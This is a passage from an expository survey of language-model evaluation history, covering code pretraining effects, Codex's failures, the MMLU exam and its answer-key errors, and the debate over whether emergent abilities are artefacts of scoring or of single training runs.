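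Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) controlled the data more carefully in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, training models with and without standalone code files. Both versions kept pages that mix code with explanations, and other text replaced the missing files. Without the files, the HumanEval score of a 1-billion-parameter model fell from 24.4 to 2.4, and that of a 5-billion-parameter model fell from 48.8 to 25.0. The larger model therefore learned a good deal of programming from code embedded in text, while the smaller one learned almost none. This fits the history of GPT-3 well, although two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

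### Where Codex failed

Codex was trained on hundreds of millions of lines of code, but Chen and colleagues expected a strong student to outperform it after one introductory course. It did especially badly on instructions with several parts. The team wrote 13 simple operations on text, such as converting it to lowercase or removing every third character, and asked Codex to chain them. Each added operation cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a person who can chain two such operations can normally chain five.

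Codex also mixed up variables. When asked to add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of all four numbers, it did not change w and left some of the numbers out of the product.

Another failure follows directly from next-word prediction. When the code in a prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even if the prompt also told it to write correct code. This gap grew with model size, because buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code, and a model that predicts text better will reproduce that pattern better.

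Copying whole programs does not seem to explain the successes. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 0.1% of generated pieces of code matched the training data, and the matches were expressions that many programmers use. But as with GPT-3's sums, a search for exact matches would miss a solution from the training data with its variables renamed.

### Does code help with anything else?

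By 2022 some researchers suspected that training on code had also made OpenAI's newer models better at reasoning. This is plausible, because the steps in a program are explicit and leave little room for ambiguity. But it was hard to check, because the models they compared also differed in many other ways. Training on code spread anyway, and Zhao and colleagues put the usual share of code in general pretraining data at 10 to 30%.

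Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, ran a controlled test with models of 374 million parameters. In one set of runs, they fixed the total training data at 132 billion tokens and varied the share of code from 0 to 90%. In another, they kept all 132 billion tokens of ordinary text and added code. Code helped with multi-digit arithmetic and with turning English sentences into logical formulas. Arithmetic scores in the fixed-total runs peaked at 40 to 50% code. Code hurt results on general knowledge questions and on tasks about word parts and implied meaning, even when the amount of ordinary text stayed the same. Across a broad set of tasks, code made results more varied and raised the best ones, but the change in the average was not statistically significant.

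Aryabumi, Üstün and Hooker (2024), in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, were more positive. In models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and world knowledge by up to 4.2%, both in relative terms. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as code. Zhao and colleagues point out that this study included web formats such as HTML and Markdown, whose files are often mostly ordinary prose.

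In a comparison where Zhao and colleagues removed only standalone programs from the training data, their main model's average maths score was 14.4% lower, in relative terms, with the programs than without them. The training budget was fixed, so the version without programs was trained on more of everything else, including maths. The effect also varied from test to test. The paper reports that code lowered the main model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, by 47%, but all four smaller models in its appendix did better on that test with code. On MATH500, another set of hard problems, all four did worse with code. I would not conclude from this that code harms advanced maths in general.

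Other studies have examined which tasks are affected by training on code and which properties of the code matter. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports that raising the share of code from 25% to 45% was associated with lower scores on physical common sense and higher scores on some social and scientific questions, but the evidence is weak because only three shares were compared. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), Waheed, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on altered versions of the same programs in 3,331 experiments. Damaging the code's structure generally did more harm than damaging its meaning, for example with misleading comments. Pseudocode and flowcharts could work as well as real code. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) found that fine-tuning on moderately complex programs helped reasoning more than using very simple or very complex ones.

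Zhao and colleagues reached a similar view of structure with a different method. They trained a small classifier to recognise code, used it to find maths texts laid out in explicit steps, like code, and replaced some of the other maths texts with them. Maths scores rose by an average of 17.6% in relative terms, with gains on hard problems and small losses on easy ones, while programming scores fell by only about 1%.

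## 2020 to 2022: exam questions, and abilities seen only in large models

In 2020 a group of researchers, most of them at UC Berkeley, tried to measure how much a model learns about school and professional subjects from its pretraining text, a broader test than adding numbers or writing short functions. Small versions of GPT-3 did about as well as guessing on their exam and the largest did far better, a pattern similar to the one in three-digit addition. By 2022 researchers were calling such abilities "emergent abilities" and had published a list of the model sizes at which they appeared.

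### An exam in 57 subjects

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced the exam usually called MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Students gathered its 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam and for Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take at the end of high school courses. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each has four answer options. Five questions per subject serve as solved examples for prompts, about 1,500 are for adjusting a system, and the remaining 14,000 or so make up the test.

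High school geography is one of the 57 subjects. It covers topics such as migration, rural land use and the growth of cities. One question is about the third stage of the demographic transition, the shift from high to low birth and death rates as a country develops. The four options combine rising or falling birth rates with faster or slower population growth. The right answer is falling birth rates and slower growth. Someone who knows only that birth rates fall can rule out two options and guess correctly half the time, so a correct answer may reflect partial knowledge.

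The prompt begins with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about high school geography. It then gives five solved questions, followed by the new question, its options and the word "Answer:". The scoring program compares only the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens A, B, C and D, and takes the most probable as the model's answer. If A gets 0.15, B 0.20, C 0.10 and D 0.05, with the other half spread over the rest of the vocabulary, the answer is B. A correct answer gets full credit even if its lead is narrow, and the model doesn't have to explain its choice.

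Guessing gives 25% on average, but individual scores vary. The geography test has 198 questions, so a guesser gets 49.5 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(198 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6 questions (3.1 percentage points). About 95% of guessers would score between 19% and 31%, so a geography score of 30% is very weak evidence that a model is doing better than guessing. For all subjects combined, the standard deviation is only about 0.4 points. A model that favours one letter could still score a little above or below 25%, because the four letters need not be correct equally often.

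Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, based on how the top 5% of candidates do in the real exams. They made an educated guess where they had no such figures, so the expert score is approximate.

### GPT-3 and a smaller rival

The table gives the first results, using the GPT-3 sizes stated in the MMLU paper. The prompts for the GPT-3 models included five solved examples, while the other models had been fine-tuned on multiple-choice or other questions.

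| Model | Parameters | Average on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.7 billion | 25.9% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 24.9% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 125 million | 27.9% |
| ALBERT, fine-tuned | 223 million | 27.1% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 1.5 billion | 32.4% |
| UnifiedQA | 60 million | 29.3% |
| UnifiedQA | 3 billion | 43.7% |
| UnifiedQA | 11 billion | 48.9% |

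Models with about 13 billion parameters can do better on exam questions than GPT-3's results alone suggest. UnifiedQA, with 11 billion parameters, beat the largest GPT-3, and its 3-billion-parameter version nearly matched that GPT-3 with about a fifty-eighth of the parameters.

In *UnifiedQA*, Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned T5, the masked-word model that turns every task into text, on eight sets of questions at once. The answer is an excerpt from a given passage in two sets, free wording in one, yes or no in one, and a choice between options in four. Each training batch contained, on average, the same number of questions from every set, regardless of the set's size. The resulting model gives its answer as text instead of a letter, and a scoring program then picks the option that shares the most tokens with that answer. Hendrycks and colleagues ran the model on MMLU with no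 further training.

UnifiedQA's training data included more than 90,000 multiple-choice questions, many from school exams in reading comprehension, while GPT-3 was given five in its prompt, so the result is not a fair comparison of masked-word and next-word prediction. It is, however, evidence against the idea that size alone determined which models passed. So is the score of the fine-tuned GPT-2, an older next-word model with 1.5 billion parameters, which was six points higher than that of the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller GPT-3 models probably scored low partly because they lacked practice with this kind of question.

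### Weak at calculation, and too sure of itself

GPT-3's scores ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry. Nine of its ten worst subjects were scientific or mathematical and involved calculation. When Hendrycks and colleagues prompted it with the acronym for the order of arithmetic operations, it correctly listed parentheses, exponents, multiplication and so on, but then completed (1 + 1) × 2 with 3. This error fits its poor results on sums with two operations.

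Hendrycks and colleagues also noted that GPT-3 seemed to learn subjects in an odd order. It scored 47.4% in college medicine and 35.0% in college mathematics, but 29.9% in elementary mathematics. The gap between medicine and elementary mathematics is large, but the gap between the two mathematics scores is close to the sampling error, which is nearly 5 points for a subject with 100 questions, the minimum in the test.

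Users also couldn't tell from GPT-3's probabilities when to trust it. When the prompt included no solved examples, its average confidence in a subject differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. Asked how many chromosomes a human body cell contains, it chose 23 with 97.5% confidence. The correct answer is 46, and 23 is the number of pairs. Many of its other confident mistakes were also correct answers to a slightly different question.

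The team tested whether more specialised text would help with professional law, using the small version of RoBERTa. The model scored 32.8% after fine-tuning on about 2,000 extra law questions, and 36.1% when it was also pretrained further on 1.6 million case summaries before fine-tuning. The team concluded that relevant text might not be enough, but they were also unsure whether larger models would solve the test.

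### Had GPT-3 seen the questions?

Since the questions came from the web, GPT-3's training data might have included some of them. Hendrycks and colleagues reasoned that a model gives the tokens of a memorised question unusually high probability. If memorisation explained the good scores, subjects with more probable questions should have higher accuracy. They found a negative correlation, −0.43 with no solved examples in the prompt and −0.56 with five. They added that most of the questions came from documents and websites that print the answers on separate pages.

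The check makes large-scale memorisation unlikely, but it compares averages for 57 subjects, which differ in many other ways. If GPT-3 had memorised one geography question in twenty, its geography average would barely have changed. The check also covered only models that already existed. Hendrycks and colleagues published the test and planned to list the sources of the questions so that later developers could exclude them from training data, but this works only if developers do exclude them.

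### Gopher and Chinchilla sit the exam

DeepMind's Gopher models show the effect of size more clearly than the comparison with UnifiedQA does, because all were trained on the same text and the same number of tokens. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports their MMLU scores subject by subject. The last row adds Chinchilla, from Hoffmann and colleagues, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but the same training compute.

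| Model | Parameters | High school geography | Average, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher family | 417 million | 26.8% | 25.7% |
| Gopher family | 1.4 billion | 28.8% | 27.3% |
| Gopher family | 7.1 billion | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 76.8% | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 86.4% | 67.6% |

In geography, the 7.1-billion-parameter model answered 66 of 198 questions correctly, Gopher 152 and Chinchilla 171. Gopher is 39 times the size of the 7.1-billion-parameter model and DeepMind trained nothing in between, so the rise from 66 to 152 is compatible with either a sudden jump at some size or steady progress throughout. The smaller model's scores also show faint signs of progress. It is about 2.7 standard deviations above guessing in geography, and its 4.5-point margin over guessing on the full test is more than ten times the sampling error.

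In high school mathematics, by contrast, larger models did no better. The four Gopher models scored 27.0%, 24.8%, 23.0% and 23.7%, all close to what guessing would give. *Scaling Language Models* concludes that larger models are unlikely to learn such topics spontaneously. Later models did learn them, but their developers changed much more than model size.

Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects, tied in two and did worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. The two models had equal training compute and Chinchilla had fewer parameters, so neither factor can explain its lead. More plausible explanations are its lower loss on ordinary text and its larger amount of training text, which gave it more chances to learn facts.

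Progress came faster than forecasters expected. In 2021, 73 forecasters competing for prizes predicted on average that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Gopher passed the first figure in December 2021, and Chinchilla passed the second in March 2022, fifteen months early.

### The pattern gets a name

In February 2022, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that large models have a predictable loss but unpredictable abilities. They compared this to climate and weather, since seasonal averages are easier to forecast than the weather on a particular day.

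They gave three examples of abrupt change: GPT-3's three-digit addition, Gopher's MMLU average, and Google's programming experiments. In the programming experiments, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous two orders of magnitude in size.

The programming example is the least convincing. In the same experiments, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in many attempts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, so whether the ability looks abrupt depends on which of the two measures one plots.

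Ganguli and colleagues distinguished this from another kind of surprise, unrelated to model size. A language model accepts any text as input, so an ability can go unnoticed until someone tries it. In *AI Dungeon*, a game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, players who chose the right inputs could still use the rest of GPT-3's abilities. The discovery that GPT-3 could write web pages was also this kind of surprise, because the model did not change when users found out.

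To look for abilities more systematically, researchers from many groups contributed tests to BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark), which grew to over 200 tasks. Some resemble ordinary schoolwork, such as arithmetic, while in others a model must unscramble the letters of a word, convert phonetic symbols into spelling or answer questions in Persian. A model can write its answer or choose among options by their probabilities. DeepMind used only the second method for Gopher, because written answers also depend on how a program picks the tokens.

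The gains from size were uneven. DeepMind compared Gopher with the best of its smaller models on 152 tasks from BIG-bench and elsewhere. In relative terms, Gopher did no better on 16 tasks, up to 25% better on 57, and more than 25% better on 79. The largest improvement was in recognising figures of speech, from 16.8% to 52.7%. Results improved a great deal on knowledge of medicine and the humanities, but little on logic and mathematics.

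### A definition and a list of thresholds

In June 2022 Wei and colleagues collected such cases and called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. On a task with a few solved examples in the prompt, this means performance stays near random until models reach some scale, then rises well above random. They added that extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted such an ability. They took the idea of emergence from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, *More Is Different*, about changes in quantity that become changes in kind.

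The table shows some of their thresholds. The last column, which is not in their list, gives the model's score at that size.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute | Score at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3×10²² | under 10% |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1×10²³ | 9 to 26% |
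| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1×10²³ | 43.9% |
| MMLU, 26 subjects | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0×10²³ | 60.0% over all subjects |
| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0×10²³ | 67.6% over all subjects |

The threshold for an ability is the model size at which the score starts to rise, and a model may need to be much larger before the ability is useful. The threshold for three-digit addition is 13 billion parameters, but a model of that size got more than nine in ten problems wrong.

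The level of the floor is also debatable. The most common sum of two random numbers from 0 to 999 is 999, and a model that always gave that answer would be right 0.1% of the time. Brown and colleagues reported a score of 0.9% for the GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters, which is low but nine times better than the best fixed guess. By a strict reading of the definition, a model half the threshold size already showed some trace of the ability.

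Wei and colleagues thought their thresholds could change. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, GPT-3 and Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA stayed near random, while Google's PaLM succeeded with 62 billion parameters and slightly less training compute than GPT-3. One possible reason was that PaLM had better training data, with more code and more languages than LaMDA's. Thresholds also fell once researchers knew which ability to aim for. In one experiment, fine-tuning on written instructions helped next-word models only if they had at least 68 billion parameters, but another group soon got a similar effect with the 11-billion-parameter T5.

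Researchers had fewer explanations for these abilities than examples of them. Wei and colleagues suggested that a problem with several steps might need a network with at least that many layers, and that questions about facts might need enough parameters to store the facts. They also considered whether strict scoring might hide gradual progress, which others later argued much more forcefully. They thought scoring could explain only part of the pattern, because the same pattern appeared on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU.

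### Does broad knowledge need 70 billion parameters?

On MMLU, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer had not beaten guessing, whereas those with 70 to 280 billion had. According to Wei and colleagues, this "could imply" that answering questions on many subjects requires a model beyond that threshold, unless it can look things up. The figure of 70 billion is just the size of Chinchilla, the smallest of the three large models they compared.

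UnifiedQA was already a counterexample when the claim was published. It had 11 billion parameters and scored 48.9%, and pretraining T5, the model it was fine-tuned from, had taken 3.3×10²² operations, about a tenth of GPT-3's. The claim was about how many parameters broad knowledge requires, so UnifiedQA counts against it even though UnifiedQA was fine-tuned and the claim concerned models given only a prompt. Fine-tuning on reading exercises and school science is unlikely to have taught the model much law or virology, so most of that knowledge had to be in T5 already.

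The Gopher models showed the same pattern on the high school part of RACE, a set of school exams in reading comprehension. The smaller models scored 27.2%, 26.0% and 30.6%, and the largest scored 71.6%. Each question comes with a passage to read, so stored facts should matter less than in MMLU, and a lack of room for facts is a poor explanation for the smaller models' low scores. ALBERT, a masked-word model with only 223 million parameters, scored about 90% on the same questions after fine-tuning. A prompted model can therefore score near chance even when a network of its size could learn to do much better.

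ALBERT also shows the limit of this argument. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions too, but it scored 27.1% on MMLU. Practice with the format did not make up for its lack of knowledge. Models seem to need both familiarity with the format and knowledge of the subjects, and that knowledge depends on pretraining as well as on size.

Later models showed that a high MMLU score does not require a large number of parameters. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 9 billion and OLMo 2 with 7 billion all score between about 63% and 72% before any chat training, according to their developers. In 2025 Alibaba reported about 73% for a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters, more than Chinchilla scored with 70 billion. Training these small models still took a lot of computation. Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of 6 × parameters × tokens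 comes to 6 × 4×10⁹ × 3.6×10¹³, or nearly 9×10²³ operations, more than Gopher or Chinchilla took. Training on more text produced much of the gain that Wei and colleagues had attributed to more parameters. Some of that text is now designed to resemble exam questions, so a score of 73% may reflect less general knowledge than it would have in 2022.

The arithmetic thresholds fell too. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested the same Llama, Gemma and OLMo models on simple addition and subtraction, again without instruction tuning or special training in arithmetic. Llama 3 got every problem right, and the other two scored between 98.5% and 99.5%. The problems differed from those given to GPT-3, but the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 plainly failed at nine in ten three-digit sums because of its training rather than a general limit on models of that size.

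### MMLU today

The best models have scored around 90% on MMLU since 2024, roughly the level that Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for experts. Scores can't rise much further, partly because the answer key is wrong in places. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 of the questions by hand and estimated that about 6.5% contain an error. Some questions have the wrong option marked as correct, some have two right options or none, and others are too unclear to answer.

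Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions they examined. Chinchilla scored 79.9% in college biology but only 53.6% in virology, and the faulty questions probably explain part of that difference. They also make very high scores suspicious, since a model can most easily match a wrong answer key if it has already seen it.

Nearly every strong model passes MMLU, so the test cannot rank them. On its 198 geography questions, the difference between 95% and 97% is four answers, which is within the sampling error. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) cites a finding that about half of all benchmarks in use no longer separate the leading models. The paper compares 34 models on graduate-level science questions and programming tasks instead of MMLU, but the top five programming scores are still within 1.3 points of each other.

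## 2023 to 2025: whether the jumps come from the scoring

Wei and colleagues had thought strict scoring could explain only part of the pattern. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that scoring could explain most of it. In their view, the models' predictions improved steadily with size, and the jumps came from how researchers scored those predictions.

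### How steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose an answer has L tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then p^L, and the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For an answer of five tokens:

| Probability per token | Whole answer right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 4 |
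| 0.4 | 1% | 3 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as p rises. The exact-match score, which counts only fully correct answers, gains 8 points as p rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and another 70 as it rises from 0.6 to 0.95. On a graph of exact match, the ability seems to appear suddenly.

Small test sets add to the effect. A model with p = 0.2 gets one answer in 3,125 right, so it is more likely than not to score zero on a test of 2,000 problems. Wide gaps between the tested model sizes also strengthen the effect.

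Schaeffer and colleagues connect p, the probability of the correct token, to model size through the loss. Since p equals e^(−loss), it rises smoothly if the loss falls smoothly as models grow. But the scaling laws cover only the average loss, and the loss on answers to arithmetic problems might behave differently.

They also acknowledge that tokens are not independent. A model that misses a carry may get two neighbouring digits wrong at once. When errors cluster like this, the share of completely right answers is higher than p^L. In the extreme case, where all the tokens of an answer are right or wrong together, the exact-match score equals p and answer length no longer distorts it. The effect of answer length may therefore be weaker than the table shows.

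### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four models from the GPT-3 family on new arithmetic problems. The models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. When answers were scored by exact match, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers appeared abruptly as model size increased. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, and found that the models improved smoothly.

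They also generated more problems so that they could measure very low scores accurately. Every model, including the smallest, did better than chance, and exact-match scores fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

This is good evidence that the smaller models' scores of zero were misleading, but weaker evidence that progress was smooth, because no model had between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* adds that some of the edit-distance curves are irregular, and that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the extra exact-match results on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. They also gave no statistical measure of how well the formula fits.

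The original GPT-3 results cover eight model sizes, and using the formula in reverse to estimate accuracy per token gives a mixed answer. A sum of two two-digit numbers has at most three digits, so if every answer took three tokens, the accuracy per token would be the cube root of the exact-match score. For three-digit addition, where answers have up to four digits, it would be the fourth root.

| GPT-3 parameters | Two-digit addition, exact match | Implied accuracy per token | Three-digit addition, exact match | Implied accuracy per token |
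|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.49 | 0.9% | 0.31 |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 0.82 | 8.4% | 0.54 |
| 175 billion | 100% | 1.00 | 80.2% | 0.95 |

The scoring explains much of the jump in three-digit addition, where the implied accuracy per token rises fairly evenly with model size, but little of the jump in two-digit addition. In two-digit addition, the implied accuracy per token rises from 0.27 for the smallest model to 0.49 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, which is 54 times larger, and then to 0.82 for the 13-billion-parameter model, which is only about twice as large again. Assuming fewer tokens per answer would make that last step larger. These conclusions depend on the 13-billion-parameter model being a typical result of training at that size.

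### BIG-bench and the vision experiments

The second test surveyed results from BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues took a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand and checked which scoring methods they appeared under. Of the 39 preferred scoring methods for BIG-bench tasks, only four showed emergent abilities, and over 92% of these abilities appeared under either exact match or the usual all-or-nothing score for multiple-choice questions.

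The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often these two scores are used, since widely used scores would account for most jumps anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-bench often scores the same task in several ways, so a real jump should have shown up under the other scores too. They also computed an emergence score, which divides the difference between a task's best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. By this measure, at most five of the 39 scores showed possible emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* objects that their threshold, a value above 100, is too high. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, though most people would call the last step a jump.

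Chance may have produced some of the listed cases. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores per task and about 10 families of models, a few combinations will look abrupt by luck. (Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of combinations at about a million, but their own figures multiply to 88,000.)

In the third test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in networks that process images. One set of networks compressed small photographs and reconstructed them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Small transformers that classified handwritten characters also improved steadily with size, but their ability seemed to jump when the score required several characters in a row to be right.

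The vision experiments show that scoring alone can produce a jump, but not that it produced the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open the possibility that language models have emergent abilities, and claim only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages.

### Whether partial credit measures the ability

Exact match is preferable for arithmetic because people want the right answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. An answer of 2724 has only one wrong token by the survey's count, but is off by 7,000. Partial credit can also reward estimation, since a model that can't add may often get the first digit right by estimating the size of the sum.

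Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score depends on what people want from the model. A model that goes from 8% to 77% of answers right has become useful for sums, which is a real change for anyone relying on it. But the p^L argument gives a reason to doubt the further inference that something equally sudden happened in the model.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues had already tested whether the jumps remain when answers can earn partial credit. For three BIG-bench tasks with written answers, they plotted every score that BIG-bench provides, including BLEU and other measures of overlap with the correct text, and the jump appeared under all of them. This is limited evidence that the jumps don't come from the scoring, because BLEU multiplies its shares of matching word sequences instead of counting correct tokens. A perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no sequence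 of four words. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%.

Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers to six tasks where Google's LaMDA models showed jumps. The loss was already falling among models whose scores were no better than chance, which supports the idea that the scoring missed some progress. But in the three tasks with written answers, the loss also began to fall faster at about the model size where the score jumped.

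In the other three tasks, which were multiple choice, the average loss on the wrong options fell along with the loss on the right one. Larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities, so they were less often confidently wrong, but this did not help them tell right options from wrong ones. The two losses diverged only at the model size where accuracy rose. A falling loss on the right answer can therefore be a poor sign of progress on the task.

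### Multiple choice

On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, the answer is a single letter, so L is 1 and the p^L argument does not apply. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute jumps on these tests to the all-or-nothing credit for each question. If the right option's probability rises from 0.24 to 0.26 while that of the most likely wrong option falls from 0.26 to 0.24, the score for that question goes from 0 to 1.

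This explanation works for one question but less well for an average over thousands. If each question crosses the threshold at a different model size, the average rises gradually. It can jump only if many questions cross at about the same size, which would itself need explaining.

Their evidence came from a test that used the Brier score, a continuous measure. For each question, the score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. On four tasks where LaMDA's performance had seemed to jump, the Brier score improved smoothly.

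Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, pointed out that a model's Brier score, where lower is better, can improve even if the model ignores the questions. On a four-option test where each letter is right equally often, a model that always gives A a probability of 1 scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each letter a probability of 0.25 scores half that, 0.75, but it doesn't use the questions either. Only a score below 0.75 is better than what a model can get by ignoring the questions.

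Du and colleagues then re-examined the four LaMDA tasks. They assumed that Schaeffer's team had divided each score by the number of options. On that basis, they calculated the score that guessing would give and found that only the largest model beat it. If the assumption is right, the smooth curves mostly show small models becoming less overconfident, and LaMDA's ability to choose the right option still appears only at the largest size.

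### One curve for models of different sizes

Du and colleagues, at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, also proposed loss as a different measure of scale. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less, and they asked whether two such models also have the same abilities.

"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" (2024) compared models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The models were tested about every 43 billion tokens on 12 sets of questions. Plotted against the loss, the scores on each set fell on the same curve for all three sizes. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and different amounts of training, gave the same result. On a given task, models with the same loss had similar scores, whether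 they had reached it through size or through longer training.

Scores on eight of the 12 sets rose from the start as the loss fell. Scores on the other four stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. Du and colleagues also scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the Brier score and the probability of the correct option. Results on both measures were no better than guessing until the loss reached the threshold.

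The form of the score cannot explain why MMLU had a threshold and RACE, a reading comprehension exam, did not. Both are multiple choice and use the same all-or-nothing score, but in these results RACE scores rose from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU is harder because it needs broader knowledge.

Scores rose gradually, however, as the loss fell further below the threshold of 2.2. The curve bends there, and the sudden jumps in earlier graphs came partly from comparing a few models on either side of the bend. For GSM8K, the evidence for a threshold comes only from exact-match scoring, because the continuous measures covered only the two exams.

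The figure of 2.2 also applies only to this experiment. Loss depends on the vocabulary and the text, so the losses of models from different developers are not directly comparable. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* cites a 2025 study by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had the same perplexity but very different abilities after a change in the kind of text. Among models trained with the same recipe, though, Du found that an ability researchers had tied to the number of parameters followed the loss more closely. "Scale" should therefore mean more than parameter count, which fits the later small models that passed MMLU after training on trillions of tokens.

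### The luck of a single training run

Most graphs of emergent abilities show only one trained model at each size, because large models are expensive to train. Training starts from random parameters and takes the text in a random order, so a second run could turn out differently. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

Researchers trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add long numbers. The models wrote the digits in reverse order, with markers to help them line up the columns. The training problems had up to 35 digits and the test problems had 40. At many sizes, some runs solved most of the test problems and others solved almost none, with few in between, although runs of the same size differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training.

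As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score of those runs both rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Suppose the chance of a successful run at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A researcher who trains one model at each size could easily get three failures followed by two successes, and would report a jump at the fourth size. Another could get a success at the second size and a failure at the third. In a companion experiment on counting, Zhao and colleagues found that performance rose almost linearly with model size for some random seeds and jumped suddenly for others, with the same data and settings.

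The results still split into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so strict scoring did not cause the split.

The longer sums also required a real minimum model size. Single-layer models never solved them, however wide they were, although they were perfect on the lengths they had been trained on. With three layers, some runs suddenly did very well. That minimum was smaller than the size at which most runs succeeded, so the first size at which a single run succeeds can be a poor estimate of the size an ability requires.

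Repeating this with full pretraining of large models would cost far too much. For MMLU, Zhao and colleagues instead took two finished models from Alibaba, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset their last attention layer and output layer to random values. They then continued training on news articles mixed with practice questions, 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the text was practice questions, the smaller model's runs split into one group that scored near 0% and another that scored 25% or more. All of the larger model's runs scored around 25% or higher.

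A score near 0% on a four-option test means that the model failed to answer with a valid letter. The split was therefore mainly between runs that had relearned the format and runs that had not, so it provides little evidence about whether models gain knowledge of law or biology suddenly. The loss on the exam answers also split into groups, while the overall training loss varied smoothly from run to run.

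If single runs can jump where the average does not, trends across many models should be smoother. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a study by Sun and Wang (2025) that analysed more than 5,000 entries on public leaderboards and found no sharp transition on any of 12 tests. The models differed in data and design as well as size, though, so if each family had jumped at a different size, averaging would have hidden the jumps.

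### Many small jumps inside a smooth total

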